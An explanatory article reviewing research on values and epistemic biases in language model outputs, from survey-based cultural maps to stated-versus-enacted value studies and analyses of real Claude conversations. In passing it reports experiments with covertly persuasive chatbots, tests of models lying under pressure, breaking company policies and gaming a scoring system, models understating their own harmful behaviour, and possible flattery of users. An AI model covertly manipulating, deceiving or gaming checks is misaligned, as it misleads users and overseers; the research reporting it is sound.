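# Value Orientations and Epistemic Biases in Language Model Outputs

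## What does it mean for an answer to carry a value?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them for facts, and also for advice and judgment, where no single answer is correct. To give advice, a model has to rank some considerations above others, such as growth above stability or independence above family. A tendency to rank them the same way is a value orientation. Researchers have looked for such tendencies in what models write about economics, politics and personal life, and in which sources models treat as credible.

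A nurse in a small town asks a chatbot whether to accept a better-paid job at a hospital in a city four hours away. One answer might start with the raise and the specialties she could train in, mention that she can drive home at weekends, and suggest trying the job for two years. Another might start with city rents and her parents' age, mention that hospitals near her are hiring too, and suggest that she ask her present employer for a raise before deciding. Every factual claim in both answers could be true, yet the first would steer her toward the job and the second away from it.

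The two answers differ partly in which considerations they include, since neither could list everything that bears on the move. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates this with shopping, where a buyer who starts with price, safety and beauty soon considers reliability, bulk, the effort of getting the product and the wish to support the seller, with no natural place to stop. Framing also matters. Four hours can be described as an easy weekend drive or as a full day lost on the round trip. Each answer also has a default, the course to take unless there is a strong reason not to. The default is to move in the first answer and to stay in the second. The recommendation is the easiest part to notice, but an answer that consisted only of a question about what she cared about most would still carry the value that the choice ought to be hers.

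Neither the nurse's request nor the first answer states that income matters more than living near her parents. An implicit value is one that shapes an output without being stated in the request or the output.

### How the models are made

Given a stretch of text, a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the model works through a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations, predicting at each point what comes next. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make good predictions more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this teaches a model a good deal. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like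 multiplication, and to continue a story about two former colleagues competing for the same job, it needs some grasp of what each of them wants.

This stage produces a base model, which has no single point of view. It will continue a union pamphlet or a bank's memo, depending on which opening it is given. Developers can turn it into a crude assistant by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Post-training makes that assistant dependable. Developers run many such conversations, judge the replies by human ratings or written principles, and adjust the model to make the replies they want more probable. A preference in the nurse's advice can therefore come from what people happened to write or from what raters and developers happened to reward.

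### Do models have values?

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts something as a value if it is a "normative consideration" that "appears to influence" how a model answers a subjective question. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and needed a definition they could apply to real conversations. "Normative" here means concerned with what is good or what someone should do, rather than what is the case. Suppose a user complains that a job does not fit. If the model suggests reshaping the role, the researchers record "personal agency". If it suggests using the mismatch to learn something new, they record "professional growth". They borrow this reasoning from economists, who infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy.

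The key word in the definition is "appears". Huang and colleagues judge a value from patterns in the responses and make no claim about what the model is like inside. Similarly, we can say that a tax code favours homeowners, and check this by working through the rates, without implying that the tax code has feelings. A drawback of the definition is that somebody has to interpret the text. In this study, Claude models interpreted conversations with Claude models, and the researchers concede that this may have made "helpful" behaviour too easy to find.

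Asking a model directly about its values or opinions measures its stated values, which are distinct from its enacted values, the ones its choices, advice or writing favour in a concrete task. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three chatbots a 40-item psychological questionnaire that describes people and asks how much each one resembles the respondent. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored low on items about power and achievement, explaining, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions". Gemini answered "a little like me", reasoning that developers and users do evaluate its performance. At least some of that gap concerns how a chatbot should describe itself, so it is weak evidence of which model would tell the nurse to go for the bigger job.

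Some philosophers and theorists think "value" is the wrong word for patterns that a model reproduces statistically from human writing. Heylighen argues that values arise in living things because they have to keep themselves going, which makes some conditions good for them and others bad. A language model, on this account, has nothing at stake, and has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues from moral responsibility. A model maps inputs to probabilities, and the program then draws from those probabilities partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is no more a choice than a roll of dice is, and that the outputs are not commitments that anyone owns.

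Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a careful version of the echo view, on which a model is like a library or a photocopier and its text gets whatever meaning it has from the human text behind it. They raise the difficulty that models can use new names for new things, and it is hard to see which human text that reference comes from. Interpretationists can solve this puzzle easily, because they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if patterns in its overall behaviour are best explained that way, which requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use a stricter standard and look at whether models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

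Marks and colleagues take a position between these. They think a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. It may be a mistake to attribute values to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains this to lay readers by comparing it to discussing Hamlet's psychology. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is, and whether it will hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

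Much of this dispute is about the word "value", and the nurse gets the same advice whichever philosopher is right. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and grants that models have such preferences, but he denies that anything matters to the models.

Stability is the part of having a value that researchers can test. Preferences that changed with every rewording of a question would hardly count as a model's values under any theory. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports erratic cultural preferences in leading models, though it stops short of calling such tests invalid, and the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that models display different values when a prompt assigns them a different profile. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more stability in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results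 with about 95,000 respondents to an international opinion survey, the World Values Survey. Individual answers varied, but around a centre. Most models lay farther from their closest country than any two countries lay from each other, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national population.

This counts against a crude echo theory, because a plain echo of humanity should be about as varied as humanity. It doesn't count against more careful versions, which already allow for post-training, and a system that only copies can still be very stable. Some of the evidence that Zhang and colleagues give for a "rigid" core is also odd. It comes from a task in which models guessed the emoji that belonged to a tweet and repeated wrong answers very consistently. It is hard to see how that consistency reflects a value.

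### Values, errors and good evidence

Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse that city rents are lower than they are. That is a factual error, which a rent index can correct. Now suppose someone checks two hundred answers about moving and finds that the mistakes nearly always understate the cost of going. A value may have caused this bias, but the two are distinct, because correct figures would remove the errors without changing the chatbot's ranking of income over being near parents. So one sign of a difference in values is disagreement that remains when both sides accept the same facts. Another check is to change the request. If the nurse writes that being near her parents matters most to her, and the chatbot still steers her toward the raise, the ranking came from the model.

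Preferences about evidence need a different check. The chatbot may systematically prefer a national wage survey to a story from the nurse's cousin, and that is justified if the survey is a more reliable guide to pay. Epistemic bias is a systematic preference for certain sources, traditions or kinds of evidence that their reliability does not justify. The chatbot would show this bias if it relied on the national survey even where the city hospital's own pay records were more accurate. A researcher can test for it by changing only the name of the institution or tradition behind a finding and keeping the finding, the method and the track record the same. If the model's trust changes with the name, something other than reliability is affecting it. The test needs to include the track record because a name can be reasonable evidence of quality when nothing else is known.

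*AI biases as asymmetries*, a review of bias types, considers people who reach for a familiar tool out of habit. The habit does no damage when the tool happens to be among the most accurate for the job, but the review still treats it as a concern because it will probably reduce accuracy over a wide enough range of tasks. Similarly, a model that always favoured large English-language journals might be right on most medical questions because those journals happen to be among the most accurate sources. A test made up only of those questions would never expose the bias.

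Answers that look purely factual can also carry values. Huang and colleagues used a model to select only conversations in which the response relied mainly on interpretation rather than facts. This filter makes sense for studying advice, but it would probably discard a request for a summary of a historical event, the kind of request for which the best experiment on default slant found an effect.

### Does it move anyone?

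In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read accurate accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to Ethnic Studies departments. They randomly assigned participants to read either Wikipedia's account or one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, written with no political instruction or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

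Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, and readers of the default GPT-4o text, which was generated without any instruction to persuade, averaged 3.57. The gap is about 0.14 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). The average would rise by the same amount if one reader in ten moved up a full point. Readers of the deliberately liberal text averaged 3.67, and readers of the deliberately conservative text averaged 3.36.

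The result is real but fragile. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect. The experiment also cannot show which account was closer to neutral, because Wikipedia was a comparison text and not a neutral baseline. An earlier study, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), did find that chatting with a covertly slanted model shifted both opinions and decisions, whatever the participants' party. An implicit value comes with no warning, and being unaware of a slant seems to matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured how far a chatbot could lower people's agreement with a misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement dropped by 1.20 points with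 no warning and by 0.86 after the heavier of two warnings that the model was politically biased.

Karell, the history experiment's senior author, suggested in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that such modest effects "could compound" in people who use chatbots often. A larger field experiment with newer models gives some reason for doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a working chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. After eight weeks, these people's opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect had not clearly grown from week to week. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert chatbot rarely had occasion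 to argue its case, and four in ten of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned.

In a side test in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This test is closer than the covert one to ordinary questions like the nurse's, because she has brought up the subject herself and wants an answer. However, neither experiment measured whether people act on career advice.

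## What values do models report, and do they act on them?

Social scientists mostly find out what people value by asking them. The World Values Survey has done so since 1981, in more than 100 countries, with questions about God, family, work, authority and trust. Researchers now put the same questions to language models, which makes it easy to compare models with people. But a model may not act on the values it states. One that rates independence as very important might still advise a nurse to stay near her parents.

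### A map of countries, with models on it

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized the survey on a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. Societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while people at the self-expression end plan their lives with more freedom from obligations to kin. The nurse's choice between a better job and her parents would fall on this axis.

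*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures that determine a country's position. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are "post-materialism" (roughly, ranking free speech and participation above order and stable prices) and an index of whether children should learn independence or obedience. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together, condenses each person's answers into two scores. A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. The two scores capture more than 70% of the variation between countries on these measures, but that figure does not apply to variation between individuals.

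Atari and colleagues found in *Which Humans?* (2023) that GPT's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries, and that the resemblance fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew. Santurkar and colleagues also compared models' answers with those of demographic groups in 2023, but only within the United States.

In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 frontier models survey questions that separate people well along the two axes. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with excerpts and charts from the article, places most of the models in the secular and self-expressive corner. Most Western liberal democracies are also in that corner, but the models are generally farther out. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception because it scored high on self-expression but was much closer to the traditional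 end.

The models also differed widely from one another, and knowing which laboratory built a model did little to predict its position. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had almost the same position on The Economist's chart, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sat beside Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash at the far end of self-expression. Tunguz also found two models from the same company, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, at opposite ends of the secular and traditional axis. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the survey to ten Chinese and ten American models, and its subtitle reports that American values persist in the Chinese ones.

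The Economist also questioned Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". So the questionnaire captures something about a model's training text, at least in an extreme case.

A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 items from the survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. A single dot for each model therefore describes its answers in one language, and the dot could be in a different place for another language.

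Sweden's dot on the map is an average of religious and secular Swedes, which pulls it toward the middle. A secular Swede with strong views about personal freedom would plot much farther out. A model that lies farther out than every country is therefore unlike any national average, but many individual people might plot near it. The same caution applies to the distances between models and countries that Zhang and colleagues measured.

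### Matching people rather than averages

Suppose a question has answers numbered 1 to 5, and half of a country chooses 1 while the other half chooses 5. A model that answers 3 matches the national average exactly, though nobody chose 3, while a model that answers 1 misses the average by two points but gives the same answer as half the country.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) avoided this problem by comparing models with individuals. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024, and selected 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, income differences, gay rights and personal values. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral each question 20 times in English and kept each model's most common answer. They dropped eight questions that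 some models did not answer.

For each question, they took the gap between a person's answer and the model's, divided it by the number of options, and subtracted the result from one. Answers of 2 and 4 on a five-option question give 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The average over all questions is that person's alignment score with that model. In the divided country above, both models would average 0.6 across the population, but the model that answered 3 would score 0.6 with everyone, while the model that answered 1 would score 1.0 with half the people and 0.2 with the rest. Individual scores show this difference and which people are in each half.

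Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer, so its high score doesn't show that it represents Europeans best. The differences between groups of people are more informative, and they were broadly similar across models.

People with more education, more money and less religion scored higher. The gap between those living most comfortably on their household income and those finding it hardest was 0.0385, or about a fifth of a step on a five-option question. Muslims, who had the lowest scores of any demographic group, scored about a quarter of a step below Protestants. Women scored only 0.0095 higher than men. People on farms or in the countryside scored higher than those in any other type of residence, and people who spend little or no time online scored relatively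 high, as did those who spend the most, which doesn't fit the picture of an urban, online elite.

The largest gap was between countries. Swedes were closer to the models than Bulgarians were by 0.0896, or nearly half a step on a five-option question. The spread between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same mix of education, income, religion and so on, which suggests that differences in these characteristics explain little of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

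Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. The 15 demographic characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country and demographics combined explained between 28% and 43%. More than half of the variation therefore remained between people who shared a country and a similar background, so a language model whose scores are close to the Swedish average still differs considerably from many Swedes.

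These figures depend on what counts as a value. In 21 of the 47 questions, respondents rate how much they resemble a person who prioritizes something such as safety or adventure. On those questions alone, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. People can share an abstract priority and still disagree about a specific issue such as European integration. Wightman and colleagues also suspect that much of the religious gap comes from questions about gender equality and gay rights, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. Another of the selected questions is about whether human activity or natural processes cause climate change. A respondent who disagrees with a model on that question may be wrong about a fact, in which case a lower score doesn't reflect the model's values.

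The repeated runs are also a reason for caution about The Economist's map. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Such variation between runs could explain some of the distance between the two DeepSeek models on the map, though it probably couldn't explain a gap from one end of the axis to the other.

### From answers to choices

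When asked directly about its values, a model can refuse to answer or choose the middle of the scale. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found both problems in small open models. When given a national character to adopt, Llama refused up to 30% of the questions, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. They then rewrote the survey's questions as dilemmas. A question about how important religion is became one about whether the model supported a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They measured the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B", so the model could not refuse.

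All three models moved farther toward the secular and self-expressive corner in the dilemmas than under direct questioning, which suggests that evasive answers can hide a leaning. But when 65 Vietnamese people answered both versions, their survey answers were significantly linked to their choices on only six of the ten topics. Although the sample was small, it seems that a dilemma written to measure the same thing as a survey question often measures something else, even in people.

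*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) compared stated and enacted values on a larger scale. Both its instruments use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

To measure stated values, the researchers used a 40-item questionnaire like the one Segerer gave to chatbots, with ratings from 1 to 6. They averaged the ratings for each value and subtracted the respondent's overall average, because some respondents rate everything highly.

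To measure enacted values, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Two language models wrote an action for each of the ten values in each situation, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options. In one question, a mother is upset because her former partner is taking their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle, without consulting her, although they had agreed he would. She can insist on her right to be consulted, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the fun her son will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions. The score for a value is how often a respondent picks its action, minus the 10% expected by chance.

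Each respondent ends up with two lists of ten numbers. The correlation between the lists was 0.32 for the ten models and 0.41 for 47 people in the United States, on a scale where 1 means the lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

A correlation of 0.32 means that the questionnaire accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the choices, so it is a poor predictor of which advice a model will favour. The comparison with people is much weaker evidence, because with only ten values to correlate, the usual 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, which includes the human figure of 0.41. The human figure is also noisy, since participants who saw the same dilemma twice gave the same answer 69% of the time.

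The low correlation doesn't show that models are hypocritical either. In the questionnaire, a model describes itself, and it may rate itself low on ambition because it is a chatbot. In the dilemmas, it chooses what somebody else should do, and it may pick an option because the advice is good, whatever value the option represents. For example, proposing a meeting is a sensible response to the bouncy castle dilemma, and a reader who cares a great deal about tradition might still choose it over a lecture on family traditions.

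The results give some support to this reading. The models' choices were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and the average person's choices correlated with the average model's at 0.99. Individual people differed far more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. The models seem to converge on the options that most people find reasonable, and the test seems not very sensitive to any differences in their values. The Economist's survey, by contrast, found many differences between models.

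Rewording the prompts changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average and choices in the dilemmas by only 2.5%, so the choices were the steadier measure. Models identified the action that matched a given value with 88.7% accuracy, so misunderstanding the values is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Huang, Qin and colleagues also gave the models an established Chinese translation of the questionnaire and found almost the same profiles as in English. This seems to conflict with Han and Liu's result, but a profile of ten broad priorities may well change less in translation than opinions on 260 separate questions. Correlations also don't detect a shift that raises or lowers all the scores together.

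### When the two questions are not the same

Some apparent contradictions come from comparing questions about different things. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) paired 23 general questions with specific situations. In one pair, which is a fair test of a principle, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the specific one is whether an autonomous car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would then hit one person, or two. Adding a situation shifted the probability that a model would follow the principle it favoured in general by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

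The first question in another pair is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose partners. In the second, the model plays Peter and must choose between a richer woman and a more attractive one. The first question is a factual one about how people behave, but Peter's choice is a matter of taste, so a model could answer yes and then choose the richer woman without contradicting itself.

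The first question in a third pair is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The second has the model complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. One answer can't show whether the model follows its principle, although a pattern over many answers could.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the lack of a neutral option matters. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To rank stated values, they asked the models which of two values mattered more and counted how many comparisons each value won. To rank enacted values, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values, and recorded which action the models chose. They varied whether a model had to pick a side or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

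With forced choice in both parts, the match between the rankings varied widely across models. It improved markedly when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions only and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no settled preference between privacy and respect. When forced to choose, it picks one anyway, perhaps because that option came first, and the ranking counts that pick as a priority. A neutral option removes such picks. In the abstract comparisons, models used it at least 48% of the time, and some used it every time.

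Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, and correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. Some versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero here means that the models mostly declined to choose, not that they acted against their stated values.

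So the same models can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the answers they are allowed to give. The higher figure, however, describes only the priorities that a model states without pressure. "Depends" may also be the best answer to a hard dilemma, and discarding it loses information about how the model handles such cases.

Mahajan and colleagues reminded models of their stated priorities by putting each model's own ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. This suggests that losing track of their priorities in complicated situations is not the only reason models fail to act on them.

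Even a choice in a dilemma is a kind of statement, since it has no consequences for the model or anyone else. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. They picked the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. This is better evidence of what models will do, but preferring tedious tasks to be short is weak evidence of whether a model values security over independence.

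### What a model can report about itself

A user might ask a model about its values instead of testing it. If the nurse asks a chatbot whether it tends to push people toward higher pay, is the answer reliable?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine sets of behavioural tests, covering demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking an organisation's policies and other conduct. They used nine models, three of them frontier models that they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one set, the user objected after a model answered an exam question correctly, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in on each exam subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and checked whether it predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave in more often.

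As an important comparison, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" rather than about the model itself. They also tried to predict each model from the other models' answers and behaviour.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
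| Model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped models predict their behaviour, but asking about "you" instead of asking a generic question did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the generic question was at least as good but not clearly better. Across all pairs of models, a model's predictions scored 0.27 against its own behaviour and 0.25 against other models' behaviour. A record of a model's past behaviour helped an outside model more than it helped the model it described.

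In the tests of exam performance and of gaming a scoring system, the models largely behaved alike, so there was perhaps little distinctive for each model to know about itself. But when models acted as customer-service agents under a company's policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and their unaided self-reports were still almost useless.

When asked about "you", models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than when asked about AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though a small advantage can't be ruled out.

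Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own habits. This could also help explain the questionnaire results. Huang, Qin and colleagues found that self-reported value profiles correlated above 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models, as one would expect if each were describing the same kind of assistant. It can't be the whole explanation, because The Economist found models at very different places on the map.

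Most of these tests concern conduct, such as giving in to a user or breaking a rule, and a model might describe its broad priorities more accurately than it predicts how often it gives in on chemistry questions. The closest test of this possibility presented each choice as a conflict between the model's stated values, and the model's predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.09. Other researchers have found that stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar object that those studies lacked a generic comparison, so the predictions might have worked equally well for any assistant.

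Indirect questions did somewhat better. When a model had to say in which of two situations it would be more likely to misbehave, instead of giving a rate, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. The researchers also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

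## Which values show in everyday advice and tasks?

Models' descriptions of their own habits are unreliable, so researchers also look for values in what models write and choose when nobody has asked about values. They have analysed real conversations, given models ordinary chores such as buying fruit, and had them settle dilemmas that people posted online.

### Labelling real conversations

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic identify a value by its apparent influence on a response. They began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's website over one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from purely factual ("What's the capital of France?") to purely personal ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations rated at the two more subjective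 levels.

To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed to identify the values that the assistant promoted in each transcript, including through framing and discretionary choices, and to name each value in one to four words. It found about four values per conversation and 3,307 different values in all, ranging from "filial piety" to "architectural clarity".

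The researchers then grouped the labels by meaning. A program converted each label into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to labels with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm grouped the labels whose numbers were close. A Claude model named each cluster, and the researchers corrected names that were unclear or wrong. Repeating this process on the clusters reduced the 3,307 labels to 266 groups, then 26, then five.

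| Category | Share of all value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, good use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Respect, personal bonds, community welfare |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethical treatment, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Autonomy, growth, authenticity |

Huang and colleagues decided in advance to use five categories, so their data don't show that Claude's values naturally fall into five kinds. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorted the 266 groups differently, using representations from an open model called Olmo, and settled on four categories. These only partly resembled the original five, although both schemes had a category for completing tasks and another for avoiding harm.

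The most common individual values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These are mostly standards for doing a job well. The researchers also tried their method on a public collection of chats. In one, a user wanted a shorter product title for an artificial mousse cake, and the labels were "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". These labels fit, but they would also fit almost any competent assistant's response.

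The method also counts which values appear, but not which one Claude favors when two conflict. Suppose Claude tells the nurse that the raise would give her financial security and that staying would keep her close to her parents. Both values could get a label, whichever option Claude recommended.

### How the values change with the conversation

The less common values depend heavily on the subject. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would appear there by chance. Suppose that, of 100,000 value labels, 1% are "healthy boundaries" and 2% come from relationship advice. Chance alone would put 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 20, "healthy boundaries" labels in relationship advice. If there are 60, the excess is 40. Dividing that by its expected random variation, √(20 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 4.4, gives a score of 9.1. The researchers required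 a score above 4.33, a strict threshold, because they were testing thousands of values at once.

By this measure, relationship advice favoured "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect", questions about the ethics of technology favoured "human agency", and controversial history favoured "historical accuracy", which scored 24.55. The emphasis on accuracy is unsurprising, since history questions call for it. The emphasis on "healthy boundaries" is more revealing, because a grandmother or a priest asked about the same relationship might have talked about patience or duty.

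Claude usually left its values unstated when giving ordinary help, but stated them when it strongly resisted what a user wanted. In conversations where the user expressed no values, the labelling model found at least one value in 98.1% of Claude's responses, but an explicitly stated one in only 36.9%. When Claude strongly resisted, the share with an explicitly stated value rose to 91.4%.

Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when users requested harmful or explicit content. It strongly or mildly supported the user's values in nearly 43%. In about a fifth of these, it expressed the same value as the user, but the labels don't show whether this was good service or flattery. The labels can also be misleading on their own. Claude tended to resist users who valued "financial gain", but this may not reflect a view about money. The value most strongly linked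 with its mild resistance was "responsible gambling", so many of these users may have been asking about betting.

### Can a Claude model label Claude?

Helpfulness was the most common label, but Claude may have applied it too readily because of its own training. Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted them in 98.8% of cases. However, the reviewers saw Claude's labels and reasoning first, and accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at it independently. Huang and colleagues also did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

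Using a different model to label the values would be a better check. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which had models debate who was at fault in moral disputes, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign values from the same list. Claude therefore didn't do the labelling, but the list still comes from conversations with Claude. The researchers caution that the list reflects one family of models in one kind of use.

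Even a perfect labeller couldn't separate a model's values from its users' requests. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations, about three times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but people also used Opus much more for academic papers and fiction. Within creative writing, Opus was no stricter, strongly resisting users in 7.9% of conversations compared with 9.4% for the main sample, which was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

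Anthropic returned to the subject in July 2026 with a sample designed for comparing models and languages. According to The Decoder, the company took 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May and divided them evenly among three newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most used with Claude. The researchers merged the earlier 3,307 values into 339 and looked for those that tended to occur together. This gave four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

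The largest differences between languages were in warmth and rigour. Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026) describes responses in Hindi and Arabic as more caring, and responses in English and Russian as more concerned with precision. People may bring different problems to Claude in each language, so a fair comparison should use similar requests in each language as well as equal numbers of conversations. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the four axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

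### Buying fruit and copyediting emails

Giving every model the same task removes the problem of different requests and covers more of what people use chatbots for. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, and its figures imply that only about 90 asked for personal advice. A quarter of those involved a clear conflict between values. Most of the other requests were for writing, information or small jobs, which also involve choices.

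In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 everyday tasks, including choosing a flight, splitting a class into study groups and tidying up an email. They ran each task 100 times on six models, all now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also paid 100 people in the United States to do all 30 tasks.

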